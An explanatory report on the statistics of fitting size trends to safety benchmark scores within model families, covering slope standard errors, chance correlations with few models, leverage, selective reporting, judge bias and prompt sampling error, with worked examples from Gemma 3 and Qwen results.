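# Fitting size trends to safety benchmark scores from a few models per developer

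## What a size trend is and how it is fitted

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers usually release several sizes together under one name, as a model family. Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, has models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, written 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. A size trend is the change in a test score from the smaller models in a family to the larger ones. When the test measures safety, people read the trend as evidence about whether larger models are safer.

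A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, most of which invite a harmful answer, with a rule for marking each response. A second language model usually does the marking. The simplest score is the violation rate, which is the share of responses marked as violations. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) uses it to test models that direct a care robot. A higher violation rate is worse, but many benchmarks report a score where higher is better, such as the percentage of safe responses or a grade from 1 to 10. A line that rises with model size can therefore mean that larger models are safer or less safe, depending on the score.

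### The straight line

To turn a handful of scores into a trend, researchers draw a straight line through them:

score = a + b × log₁₀(size)

log₁₀(size) is the power to which 10 is raised to give the size. With size in billions of parameters, it is 0 for a 1B model, 1 for a 10B model and 2 for a 100B model. The constant a is the height of the line at 1B. The slope b is the change in score for each tenfold increase in size, called a decade.

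Three or more points rarely lie on one line, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing among the lines that nearly fit. Least squares takes the vertical distance from each point to the line, squares it, adds up the squares, and picks the line with the smallest total. Because of the squaring, a miss of two points costs four times as much as a miss of one. The slope that results is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

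where xᵢ is the log size of model i, yᵢ is its score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the models. The top of the fraction is large when models of above-average size also have above-average scores. The bottom measures how widely the sizes spread. The line always passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), and that settles a.

Four published scores make a convenient example. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, reports unsafe rates for the four Gemma 3 models under a heading that calls larger models less safe. A least-squares fit to those rates gives a = 5.9 and b = 6.8:

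| Model | log₁₀(size in billions) | Unsafe rate (%) | Fitted line (%) | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.00 | 6.2 | 5.9 | +0.3 |
| 4B | 0.60 | 8.6 | 10.0 | −1.4 |
| 12B | 1.08 | 15.6 | 13.3 | +2.3 |
| 27B | 1.43 | 14.5 | 15.7 | −1.2 |

The fitted unsafe rate rises by 6.8 percentage points per decade (a tenfold increase in model size). A doubling is 0.301 decades, because log₁₀(2) is 0.301, so the rate rises by about 2.0 points per doubling. Gemma 3 spans 1.43 decades, so the fitted line rises 9.7 points from the smallest model to the largest. The measured difference between those two models is 8.3 points.

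The log scale suits model sizes because developers choose them by ratio. The seven members of Qwen2.5 have 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each two to three times the one before. They are roughly evenly spaced on a log axis, whereas five of the seven fall in the lowest fifth of an ordinary axis. Fitting a line on log size also assumes that the step from 1B to 10B changes the score by as much as the step from 10B to 100B. With the four Gemma 3 rates, a line on log size reaches an unsafe rate of about 20% at 100B, while a line on plain size reaches about 39%. The two lines are much harder to tell apart within the range of the data.

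Some researchers also take the logarithm of the score, so that the slope describes multiplying the score rather than adding to it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It finds that each doubling of model size multiplies the probe's error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family, so a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.40. For scores with a floor and a ceiling, there is a case for leaving the score as it is. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a paper on document search with no safety content, had preregistered a fit with logarithms on both axes but then fitted the plain score against log₁₀(N). It made this change because the score can only lie between 0 and 1, the score's decline looked close to straight on that scale, and a power law suits quantities that span several orders of magnitude. Both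 fits agreed on the direction of the differences of interest. The same reasoning applies to violation rates, which also lie between 0 and 1, at least while they stay away from those limits.

### Why one developer at a time

Companies differ in their training data, how much effort they put into safety and what they want a model to refuse. A line fitted through models from many companies mixes the effects of those differences with the effect of size. Comparing models within one family removes much of this mixing. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, compares sizes within the Qwen and Gemma families and Meta's Llama family on the grounds that the members share an architecture and a post-training procedure, and "differ only in size". Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. Outsiders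 can seldom check in full whether the developer changed only the size, but this is a far better assumption within a family than between companies.

Slopes also vary between families, which a single line for all models would hide. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, each of five families closely follows its own straight line, but the factor per doubling of size ranges from 0.76 for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Mistral's Ministral-3. The alternative is to pool the models in one regression. *VMDT* (2025), a trustworthiness benchmark for models that process video, does this with a log₁₀(size) term and a separate constant for each class of models.

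A trend fitted within one family has few points, because each size needs its own training run and a family seldom has more than eight sizes. Qwen2.5 has seven, which is unusually many, while Gemma 2 has three and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, has two. The four newer families in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* have only 13 models between them. Adding prompts makes each score more precise, but a benchmark with 75,000 prompts still yields one point per model.

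### Verdicts and the number of sizes behind them

Claims about size and safety are common in benchmark papers, and they disagree.

The result most favourable to large models comes from *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese. Each conversation moves step by step toward a breach of medical ethics, and two judge models graded every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The paper plots the average grade against parameter count, on a log axis, for five series of models, and the larger models scored higher in all five. Only five series in its list of tested models have more than one stated size. Qwen3 has four, and GPT-OSS, MedGemma, HuatuoGPT-o1 and II-Medical have two each, so four of the five trends apparently compare only two models. A line fits any two points perfectly, so a plot of two models can't show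 that a line is the wrong description.

Some of these trends also depend on the language of the test. Liu and colleagues ran the medical models on an equivalent English benchmark and measured the share of conversations in which every answer scored above 2. For MedGemma, that share rises from 26.1% at 4B to 34.8% at 27B in Japanese, but is almost the same at both sizes in English, at 16.4% and 16.1%. The 8B and 32B II-Medical models also have equal shares in English, at 8.0%, although HuatuoGPT-o1 improves with size in both languages.

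In *SAGE*, by contrast, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) saw no apparent trend with size. Their system has one model play a persistent user with a set personality for up to seven turns, and they count the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply. They ran 900 conversations with each of seven models, and attribute the differences to how each developer weighs safety against usefulness. The models were three pairs (Llama-2 at 7B and 13B, Phi-3 at 3.8B and 14B, and Mistral 7B with the larger Mixtral 8x7B) plus GPT-4o, which they treat as the largest although OpenAI has not published its size. A trend could hardly have shown up in three pairs unless it was steep, so although "no apparent trend" describes their plot fairly, it is weak evidence that size makes no difference.

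An older study, *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024), covers more model sizes. It introduced M-ALERT, a benchmark with 15,000 prompts in each of five languages, and tested about 40 models. Friedrich and colleagues found no clear improvement with parameter count and suggested that the quality of safety tuning might matter more. Their tables include seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2, each as both a base model (before instruction tuning) and an instruct model. A line fitted to the seven Qwen2.5 instruct models rises by 4.0 points of safety score per tenfold increase in parameters. But the score gains 8.3 points between 0.5B and 1.5B, and only 2.5 more between 1.5B and 72B. The three Gemma 2 instruct models all score about 99%, and their slope is 0.3. The slope for the Qwen2.5 base models is 12.9, about three times as steep as for the instruct models,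 on the same prompts and with the same judge. Friedrich and colleagues also described the trend as clearer for base models. A slope therefore depends on the stage of training as well as on the model family and the test.

Studies also disagree about individual model families. *SSP-Bench* finds that Gemma 3 becomes less safe with size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which measures how often attacks succeed, finds that the Gemma family becomes safer with size, based on two plotted models. It also finds that safety falls with size in Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek series. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, reports that safety consistently improves with size in DeepSeek and Qwen3. The disagreement over GPT-OSS is the most striking because the family has only two models, 20B and 120B. Liu and colleagues find the larger one safer in Japanese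 medical conversations, if GPT-OSS is among their five series, as their model list implies. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* finds it less safe under attack. Because the models are the same, the reversal must come from what the tests measure or from error in the scores.

*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) reports a "scale paradox" because Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.3 70B by 0.66 points on a 15-point scale. The difference is statistically clear over 300 questions. However, the comparison includes only two models, and they come from separate releases, so it is also doubtful that they share a training recipe.

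Studies of size trends usually have this little data. In the independent preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Canale tabulates the directions that earlier studies reported for seven kinds of risk and says that most of the comparisons involve two to five sizes within one family. For both jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the table lists some results as worse with scale, some as better, and some as flat or mixed. Part of that spread is probably real, since the studies used different attacks and training methods, but it is hard to say how much with so few sizes in each study.

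### Three uses of a slope

Statisticians distinguish between using a regression to describe, to predict, and to estimate the effect of a cause. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023), a critique of practice in health research, discusses published examples in which the analysts never made clear which purpose they had in mind. Papers on size trends often leave the purpose unclear too, and the Gemma 3 line shows why this matters.

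As a description, the line summarises the results of four models on one benchmark, where the unsafe rate rose by about 7 points for each tenfold increase in size. This requires very little of the data, but it is of limited use because anyone choosing among those four models can look up their rates.

Prediction means estimating the score of a model that nobody has tested. The line predicts an unsafe rate of 12% for an 8B Gemma 3 and 18% for a 70B one. The 70B prediction is much riskier because 70B is well beyond the measured sizes, while 8B lies between them. Both predictions need an interval to show how far off they may be. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports such intervals when it extends its six-point lines from 200,000 to as far as 1 million. A prediction can be accurate even if nobody knows what causes the trend. If a developer always gives its larger models more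 safety training, the line will predict the next large model well for as long as that practice continues, even if parameter count itself has no effect on the unsafe rate.

People usually want to know the effect of size itself, meaning how the score would change if the developer had trained the same model with ten times the parameters and changed nothing else. *Regression and Causality* (2020) warns that, outside a causal framework, a regression may predict well, but its coefficients are not guaranteed to explain anything. In the example of the developer with the habit, safety training is a confounder, and the slope includes its effect as if it were due to size. Liu and colleagues move from description to causal explanation when they suggest that more parameters may let a model absorb safety constraints more firmly. They present this as a possibility, and their plot of released models cannot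 show more than that. Estimating the effect requires varying size while holding the training procedure fixed, as Canale attempts by using one fine-tuning recipe on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B.

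## What a line through three to eight models can show

If a developer trained models of the same sizes again with different random seeds, the scores would shift a little, and so would the fitted slope. The slope's standard error measures how much it would vary across such repetitions. With three to eight models, the standard error is often large compared with the slope, and it can only be estimated from the same few scores.

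### The standard error

The usual calculation assumes that each score equals the value on a true straight line plus an error. It also assumes that the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every model. The error includes everything that moves a model off the line, such as quirks of its training run and noise in the test.

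Write Sxx for Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², the spread of the log sizes. The least-squares slope is then a weighted sum of the scores, in which model i has the weight (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. The squared weights add up to 1/Sxx, so

standard error of b = σ / √Sxx

Nobody knows σ, so researchers estimate it from the residuals:

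s = √( Σ residual² / (n − 2) )

The divisor is n − 2 because least squares places the line as close to the points as possible, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors. Fitting two quantities, a and b, leaves n − 2 degrees of freedom. With two models, no degrees of freedom remain, so both residuals are zero and the data contain no information about σ.

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is

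b ± t(n−2) × s / √Sxx

The multiplier t(n−2) comes from Student's t distribution. It would be 1.96 if σ were known, but it is 4.30 for four models and 12.71 for three. It is this large because a few points can lie close to a line by luck, which makes s far too small. With four models, a 95% interval for σ itself runs from half of s to more than six times s. Intervals calculated with 1.96 instead would cover the true slope 81% of the time with four models and 70% with three.

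### More models or a wider range

Two things narrow the interval for a given σ: more models and a wider range of sizes. When n sizes are evenly spaced on the log scale over R decades,

Sxx = R² × n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1))

Canale gives this formula in natural logarithms, in a plan for measuring how the effort of safety training grows with model size. His half-widths per unit of ln(size) are 0.87σ for five sizes over two decades and 0.63σ for seven. A decade is 2.303 of these units, so multiplying by 2.303 gives the half-widths per decade. The other rows below are calculated from the same formula.

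| Models over two decades | t(n−2) | Standard error per decade | 95% half-width per decade | 95% half-width per unit of ln(size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | 0.71 s | 9.0 s | 3.9 s |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.67 s | 2.9 s | 1.25 s |
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.63 s | 2.0 s | 0.87 s |
| 6 | 2.78 | 0.60 s | 1.7 s | 0.72 s |
| 7 | 2.57 | 0.57 s | 1.5 s | 0.63 s |
| 8 | 2.45 | 0.54 s | 1.3 s | 0.57 s |

Suppose the true slope is 5 points per decade and the fit recovers it exactly. For the interval to exclude zero, the residual standard deviation must be below about 0.6 points with three models, 1.7 with four and 3.4 with seven. For his own measure, Canale similarly concludes that estimating a slope to within ±0.1 per unit of ln(size) requires the scatter around the line to be below 0.11 with five sizes over two decades, and below 0.19 with eight sizes over 2.2 decades.

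In the table, going from three models to four reduces the standard error by only 5% but the half-width by two thirds, almost entirely because t falls. The fourth model helps mainly by showing how far the points scatter, and adds little to the estimate of the slope. Beyond about six models, t changes slowly, and each further model within the same range brings only a modest improvement.

Widening the range of model sizes does not change t, but doubling the number of decades halves the half-width, whatever the number of models. Going from four models to seven over two decades reduces the half-width about as much as spreading four models over four decades instead of two. The four Gemma 3 models span only 1.43 decades, and their half-width is 4.0 s. Five evenly spaced models over that range would reduce it to 2.8 s, and four evenly spaced models over two decades would reduce it to 2.9 s.

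For a fixed range of model sizes, the slope's standard error is smallest when half the models are at each end. But without models in between, there would be no way to check whether the relation is straight, and developers choose their sizes for other reasons. A single straight line is also less plausible over a very wide range.

### What pure noise produces

Even if size has no effect and the scores differ only by chance, a line fitted to a few models will still slope up or down, and it will often fit well.

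If the scores are pure noise, a line fitted to n scores against log size has an average R squared of 1/(n − 1). Subtracting the average from the scores leaves a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, which is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The log sizes, after the same subtraction, give one fixed direction. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so R squared is the squared coordinate of the random direction along the fixed one. The n − 1 squared coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/(n − 1).

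With four models, the space has three dimensions, and the possible directions form the surface of a sphere. Archimedes proved that slices of equal thickness cut from a sphere have equal curved surface area. The cosine is the random point's height along a fixed axis, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Four models with no trend are therefore as likely to have a correlation between 0.9 and 1 as one between 0 and 0.1.

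| Models | Average R squared | Chance of a correlation beyond ±0.9 | Chance of a perfect ordering | Correlation needed for the 95% interval to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 29% | 1 in 3 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 10% | 1 in 12 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4% | 1 in 60 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1% | 1 in 360 | 0.811 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.6% | 1 in 2,520 | 0.754 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 1 in 20,160 | 0.707 |

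The ordering column counts the cases in which scores rise with every increase in model size or fall with every increase. Two of the n! possible orders qualify. The calculation assumes that there are no ties and no trend, but it doesn't assume a normal distribution. With four models, even a perfect ordering turns up in 8% of cases, so no test based on ranks alone can reach the conventional 5% level.

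An R squared of 0.8 would be strong evidence of a trend with eight models but weak evidence with three. When there is no underlying trend, half of all sets of three models still have an R squared above 0.5, and more than a quarter exceed 0.8.

### The Gemma 3 trend in full

The four Gemma 3 rates published in *SSP-Bench* illustrate these quantities with real data. The paper does not fit a line to the rates, so the regression figures below are this report's own calculations from those rates.

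The four Gemma 3 unsafe rates, 6.2%, 8.6%, 15.6% and 14.5%, agree with the safety rates in the paper's full ranking of models. However, a table comparing two judge models lists Gemma 3 27B as safe on only 13.5% of prompts under the main judge, compared with 85.5% in the ranking. GPT-4o is also lower in that table, at 42.0% instead of 68.0%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the table omits the smaller Gemma 3 models. The calculation uses the rates that recur across the paper.

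The squared residuals add up to 8.9. Dividing by the two degrees of freedom and taking the square root gives s = 2.1 points. Sxx is 1.154 and its square root is 1.07, so the standard error of the slope is 2.1/1.07, or 1.96 points per decade. The slope of 6.8 is 3.5 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval has a half-width of 4.30 × 1.96 = 8.4 and runs from −1.7 to 15.2 points per decade (calculated from unrounded figures).

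R squared is 0.86, so the correlation is 0.926. The p-value is the chance that pure noise would give a correlation at least this far from zero. With four models, pure noise makes every correlation from −1 to 1 equally likely, so the p-value is 1 − 0.926, or about 0.07. The order of the rates is even weaker evidence. The 27B model is out of sequence, and eight of the 24 possible orders are at least this close to a steady rise or a steady fall.

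The best estimate is a substantial worsening with size, but the data are also compatible with no trend, a slight improvement, or a worsening twice as steep. An R squared of 0.86 is consistent with this uncertainty, because R squared compares the scatter around the line with the scatter around a flat average and doesn't account for how few points there are. A line has two adjustable quantities, so it can easily fit four points closely.

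R squared also does not measure how much size matters. *SSP-Bench* also lists the same four models' unsafe rates on an older, fixed leaderboard: 6.7%, 7.5%, 7.6% and 7.8%. A line through these rates has a slope of 0.7 points per tenfold increase in size, about a ninth of the other line's slope, but its R squared is higher, at 0.89.

The slope's interval matters for claims that go beyond these four models, such as what Google's training recipe does as size grows or how a model of another size would score. If the slope only describes the four models, there is nothing to be uncertain about. For the broader claims, the models are noisy observations of a relation that would have produced slightly different results on another occasion, even though nobody drew them at random from a larger set.

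Even then, the interval covers only the scatter around the line on one test. For comparison, in *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models at the same four sizes through 36 Norwegian scenarios about healthcare, public services, language and safety. A second model questioned each of them over five turns, and a judge graded the severity of any failure on a scale where 100 is safest. The average scores were 3.8, 13.7, 35.3 and 37.6. A line through them rises by 26 points for each tenfold increase in size, with an interval from 6 to 45 that excludes zero, so the larger models are safer on that test. The two results don't contradict each other statistically, because they are slopes of different quantities. Even a narrow interval on either test would not settle whether Gemma 3 gets safer with size in general.

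### Leverage and dropping one model at a time

The four models don't contribute equally to the line. The leverage of a model measures how strongly the line follows its score:

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Sxx

If one model's score rose by one point and the others stayed the same, the fitted line at that model's size would rise by hᵢ points, where hᵢ is the model's leverage. The leverages always add up to 2, the number of fitted quantities, so they average 0.5 in a family of four. The smallest and largest models have the most leverage.

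| Gemma 3 model | Leverage | Change in slope if its rate rose by 1 point | Slope without this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.77 | −0.67 | 7.5 |
| 4B | 0.28 | −0.15 | 6.5 |
| 12B | 0.33 | +0.26 | 5.9 |
| 27B | 0.62 | +0.57 | 8.5 |

The 1B model's small residual, 0.3 points, is weak evidence that it fits the trend, because its leverage is 0.77 and the line follows it closely wherever it lies. Had its unsafe rate been 12% instead of 6.2%, the slope would have been 2.9 instead of 6.8. A fairer check is to fit a line to the other three models and use it to predict the 1B model's rate. The error is then 1.1 points, more than four times the residual.

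The smallest model's score influences the slope more than any other score in the family. This matters for safety benchmarks because the smallest model is often unusual. It may fail to understand a harmful request, or refuse nearly everything.

The last column shows the slope after removing each model in turn, a check known as leave-one-out refitting. All four slopes are positive, ranging from 5.9 to 8.5, so no single model creates the trend. This range is much narrower than the interval from −1.7 to 15.2, but any two of the fits share two of their three models, so they are bound to resemble each other. The range therefore does not show what four new training runs would give. Taken alone, each three-model fit has a 95% half-width between 11 and 63 points per decade.

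Even when scores are pure noise, the fitted slope often keeps the same sign whichever model is dropped. With three models, dropping one leaves a pair, and the three pairs agree in direction exactly when scores rise or fall steadily with size, which has a one-in-three chance. With four evenly spaced models, a geometric calculation gives a 43% chance that all four leave-one-out slopes have the same sign. Leave-one-out refitting is therefore good at exposing a trend that depends on one model, but passing the check adds little evidence for a trend.

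### Predicting a model of another size

The Gemma 3 line predicts an unsafe rate of 12% at 8B and 18% at 70B. The uncertainty of such a prediction has three parts: the new model will have an error of its own, the height of the line is uncertain, and so is its slope. The 95% prediction interval combines them:

predicted score ± t(n−2) × s × √( 1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx )

where x₀ is the log size of the new model. Under the root, the 1 stands for the new model's own error and 1/n for the height of the line. The last term is for the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the average size.

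For an 8B model, close to the middle of the range, the last term is almost zero, but the interval still runs from 2% to 22%. This is wider than the spread of the measured rates, 6.2% to 15.6%, so the line is not useful for predicting the rate of a model between two tested sizes. For a 70B model, the interval is 5% to 32%. It is only modestly wider because the other two terms are already so large and because the formula assumes that the same straight line continues beyond 27B. If the relation bends, the true uncertainty at 70B is greater than the formula gives.

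Having seven models instead of four helps because the 1/n term shrinks, t falls from 4.30 to 2.57, and a given target size usually lies fewer standard deviations from the average. But the new model's own error remains, however many existing models are in the fit.

### Striking slopes among many

The odds so far apply to one family that a researcher picked before seeing the scores. Benchmark papers usually test several families and discuss the trend that stands out. If six developers each have four models and size has no effect in any of them, the chance that at least one correlation exceeds 0.9 in either direction is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With three models each it is 87%, and with five it is 20%.

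Splitting a benchmark into categories has a similar effect. *SSP-Bench* reports unsafe rates for nine kinds of harm. Lines through the four Gemma 3 models have slopes from −2.8 points per decade for toxicity to 10.7 for deception, and five of the nine correlations exceed 0.9. The highest, 0.993, is for a category of ethical and sensitive topics, where the rates are 4.76%, 9.52%, 14.29% and 19.05%, which match one, two, three and four unsafe answers out of 21. This trend has the lowest p-value of the nine, 0.007, yet one more unsafe answer from the 1B model would lower its slope from 9.8 to 6.6. *SSP-Bench* makes no claim about this category, but a paper that reported only its clearest trend would report this one.

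Selection also distorts the size of the slopes that remain. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a statistically significant result from a small, noisy study can mislead. A Type S error is an estimate with the wrong sign, and a Type M error is an estimate that exaggerates the size of the effect, which they measure by the factor of overestimation. They recommend using an assumed true effect to calculate both risks before and after a study. The University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* attributes the problem to researchers who overestimate the effects they expect to find and then collect data too variable to detect the real ones.

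The same calculation works for a size trend. Suppose a hypothetical family has the same sizes as Gemma 3 and enough scatter that the true standard error of its slope is 2 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the estimate above. A slope counts as a finding only if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| True slope (points per decade) | Chance of a finding | Average exaggeration among findings | Findings with the wrong sign |
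|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.0 times | 4% |
| 1 | 6% | 3.4 times | 17% |

If the true slope is 1 point per decade, the families that yield a finding would suggest a slope of over 3 points on average, and about one in six would have the wrong sign. This comes partly from unusually steep slopes and partly from unusually small residuals. When four points happen to lie close to a line, s underestimates the scatter, and an ordinary slope passes the test.

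These figures depend on the assumed true slope, which must come from outside the data, and statisticians disagree about how useful they are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures help neither with designing a study nor with interpreting its results. It instead favours testing against the smallest effect that would matter, while controlling the rate of false positives. For a size trend, that means choosing the smallest slope that would matter, such as 2 points per decade, and testing whether the data rule out anything smaller. The Gemma 3 interval fails that test by a wide margin.

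In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he would not typically use the tools himself, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. But selection can exaggerate results even without p-values. If a researcher fits six lines and puts the steepest in the abstract, the reader will tend to get an exaggerated slope. The best protection is knowing how many families and categories the researcher examined. This matters for the Gemma 3 result, because *SSP-Bench* scored 24 models on four services and gave this trend its own heading.

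### A correlation of −0.999

The strongest correlation in this literature comes from a second experiment by Gautam and colleagues. They tested Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 models on four sets of Norwegian scenarios and three sets of English ones, with ten runs each. The Qwen models scored higher in English, by 45 points at 4B, 37 at 9B, 24 at 27B and 21 at 35B. Gautam and colleagues report that this gap narrows roughly in line with the logarithm of model size, with r = −0.999.

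The sentence that reports the correlation of −0.999 doesn't give the number of models, but it is almost certainly four. The same sentence reports a gain of 13.9 points per doubling of size on Norwegian healthcare scenarios. A line fitted to the four Qwen scores gives the same 13.9, while a fit without the 35B model gives 15.0. The language gaps of the four models also give a correlation of −0.999.

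For a single correlation chosen in advance, pure noise would produce a value this extreme in about one of every thousand four-model families. The English advantage of these Qwen models very probably does shrink from the smallest to the largest. The measured gaps scatter around the line with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, but the spread between repeated runs implies that each gap is uncertain by 2 to 3 points. Errors that large would normally put the gaps farther from the line, so the near-perfect fit is partly luck.

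Gautam and colleagues describe the Gemma 3 models as having a stable Norwegian advantage. The advantage more than doubles with size, from 10 points at 4B to 14 at 12B and 22 at 27B, and the correlation of the gap with log size is −0.96. But with only three models, the p-value is 0.18, and the interval for the slope is wide enough to include a steep rise, a steep fall and no change. These results therefore don't firmly support calling the advantage either stable or growing.

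The Qwen correlation also depends on what counts as size. The 35B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. Gautam and colleagues put that number at 3.5 billion and suggest that it matters more for safety than the total. Counting the model as 3.5B instead of 35B weakens the correlation from −0.999 to −0.29.

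## Errors in the scores and in the model sizes

The standard error of a slope depends on σ, the typical distance between a model's score and the true line. Several unrelated things contribute to it. A benchmark uses one set of prompts out of many possible ones, a model chooses its words partly at random, and the judge misreads some answers. The random seed of the training run matters too, and models in a family differ in ways other than size. Independent errors add up as variances, so roughly

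σ² = (V_prompts + V_decoding + V_marking) / m + V_run + V_model

where m is the number of prompts. V_decoding is the variance from the random choice of words, V_marking comes from the judge's random mistakes, V_run from the training run, and V_model from lasting differences between models that have nothing to do with size. Only the first three shrink as the benchmark grows.

### Prompts and decoding

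If a model behaves unsafely on a share p of m independent prompts, the standard error of its violation rate is √(p(1 − p)/m). With 270 prompts, as in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points for a rate of 50% and 1.8 points for a rate of 10%.

The standard treatment, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), justifies this formula by treating the prompts as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. It splits the variance into one part from differences in difficulty between prompts and another from variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Asking each prompt several times and averaging reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a prompt correctly is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging two answers per prompt then cuts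 the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds.

Evaluators often set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero instead. Repeated runs then agree, but the score is not necessarily more precise. In a true-or-false version of the example, the model now always answers correctly on prompts it would have got right 60% of the time, and never on prompts it would have got right 40% of the time. This triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4, the same as the total variance of single random answers. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. The care-robot benchmark ran its models at temperature zero wherever the setting was available, so its scores still have the full sampling error of up to 3 points.

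The formula also understates the standard error when prompts resemble each other. If prompts come in groups of k, and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. The care-robot benchmark has nine categories of 30 instructions, and for most categories, a language model wrote all 30 in a single request. A correlation of just 0.05 within categories would raise the standard error from 3.0 to 4.8 points.

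Using the same prompts for every model has the opposite effect on comparisons. A prompt that trips up one model tends to trip up its relatives, so part of the sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of r across prompts, the variance of their difference is 1 − r times what it would be with separate prompts. A correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's text gives a reduction of one third for this case, but his own formula gives one half.)

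The same idea works for a slope. The slope is a weighted sum of the models' scores, so it equals the average of the slopes fitted to each prompt separately. Dividing the standard deviation of those m slopes by √m gives a standard error that accounts for the models sharing the same prompts. It measures how much the slope would vary if the same models answered new prompts.

### The judge

A judge that is equally strict with every model shifts all the scores together, which moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. Random marking errors average out over many prompts. A judge that is stricter with some models than with others is a bigger problem, because a larger benchmark doesn't remove the difference.

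*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how scores can depend on the judge. The benchmark tests literary and linguistic analysis, not safety, but its marking system is much like that of a safety benchmark. Two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B, marked the same 36,227 answers with the same instructions and reference answers. They gave identical marks 66.5% of the time. Qwen's average was 8 points higher, which would leave a slope unchanged if the difference were the same for every model. But Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B second of 17 models, while Sol ranked it eleventh, as did human experts marking a separate set of answers. The slope of a line fitted to a family that included this model could therefore change considerably with the choice of judge.

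Taking the majority of several votes from one judge reduces the noise from that judge's inconsistency, but not the noise from differences between judges. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, compared four judges that each voted three times on 1,200 responses. Real differences between the responses accounted for 67% of the variance in the votes. About half of the rest came from inconsistent votes by the same judge on the same response, and the other half from differences between judges.

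A judge's bias can also grow with model size. This changes the slope of the fitted line without adding scatter, so the residuals do not reveal it. Keough found that longer responses received worse sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18 overall and above 0.5 in two of the seven prompt categories. He could not tell whether longer responses contained more flattery or the judges penalised length. If the judges do penalise length and larger models write longer responses, the larger models will look more sycophantic than they are.

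Scores also depend on how failed answers are counted. In the LALA test, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning produced no readable answer to 35.5% of the reworded questions. It scored 19.3% when failures counted as zero and 29.8% when Foster and colleagues left them out. A safety benchmark might instead count an empty reply as safe, which would raise the model's score.

### What more prompts cannot remove

The table gives the standard error of the slope for a family with the four Gemma 3 sizes and violation rates near 50%, assuming that the models scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to the prompts. It also assumes that the four models' sampling errors are independent. If the models shared prompts, the standard errors in the first few rows would be somewhat smaller.

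| Prompts | Sampling error of each score (points) | Total scatter (points) | Standard error of the slope (points per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 270 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 halves the standard error, but going beyond 10,000 barely reduces it further, because the remaining scatter comes from differences between the models.

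In real data, that remaining scatter can be much larger than 2 points. In the care-robot study, a regression on size and release date across 45 open-weight models left a residual variance of 0.022, or a standard deviation of 14.8 points. Sampling error of at most 3 points accounts for no more than about 4% of that variance, so even with unlimited prompts the standard deviation would be about 14.5 points. These models come from four families, so the scatter within a single family may well be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller before the number of prompts became the main concern.

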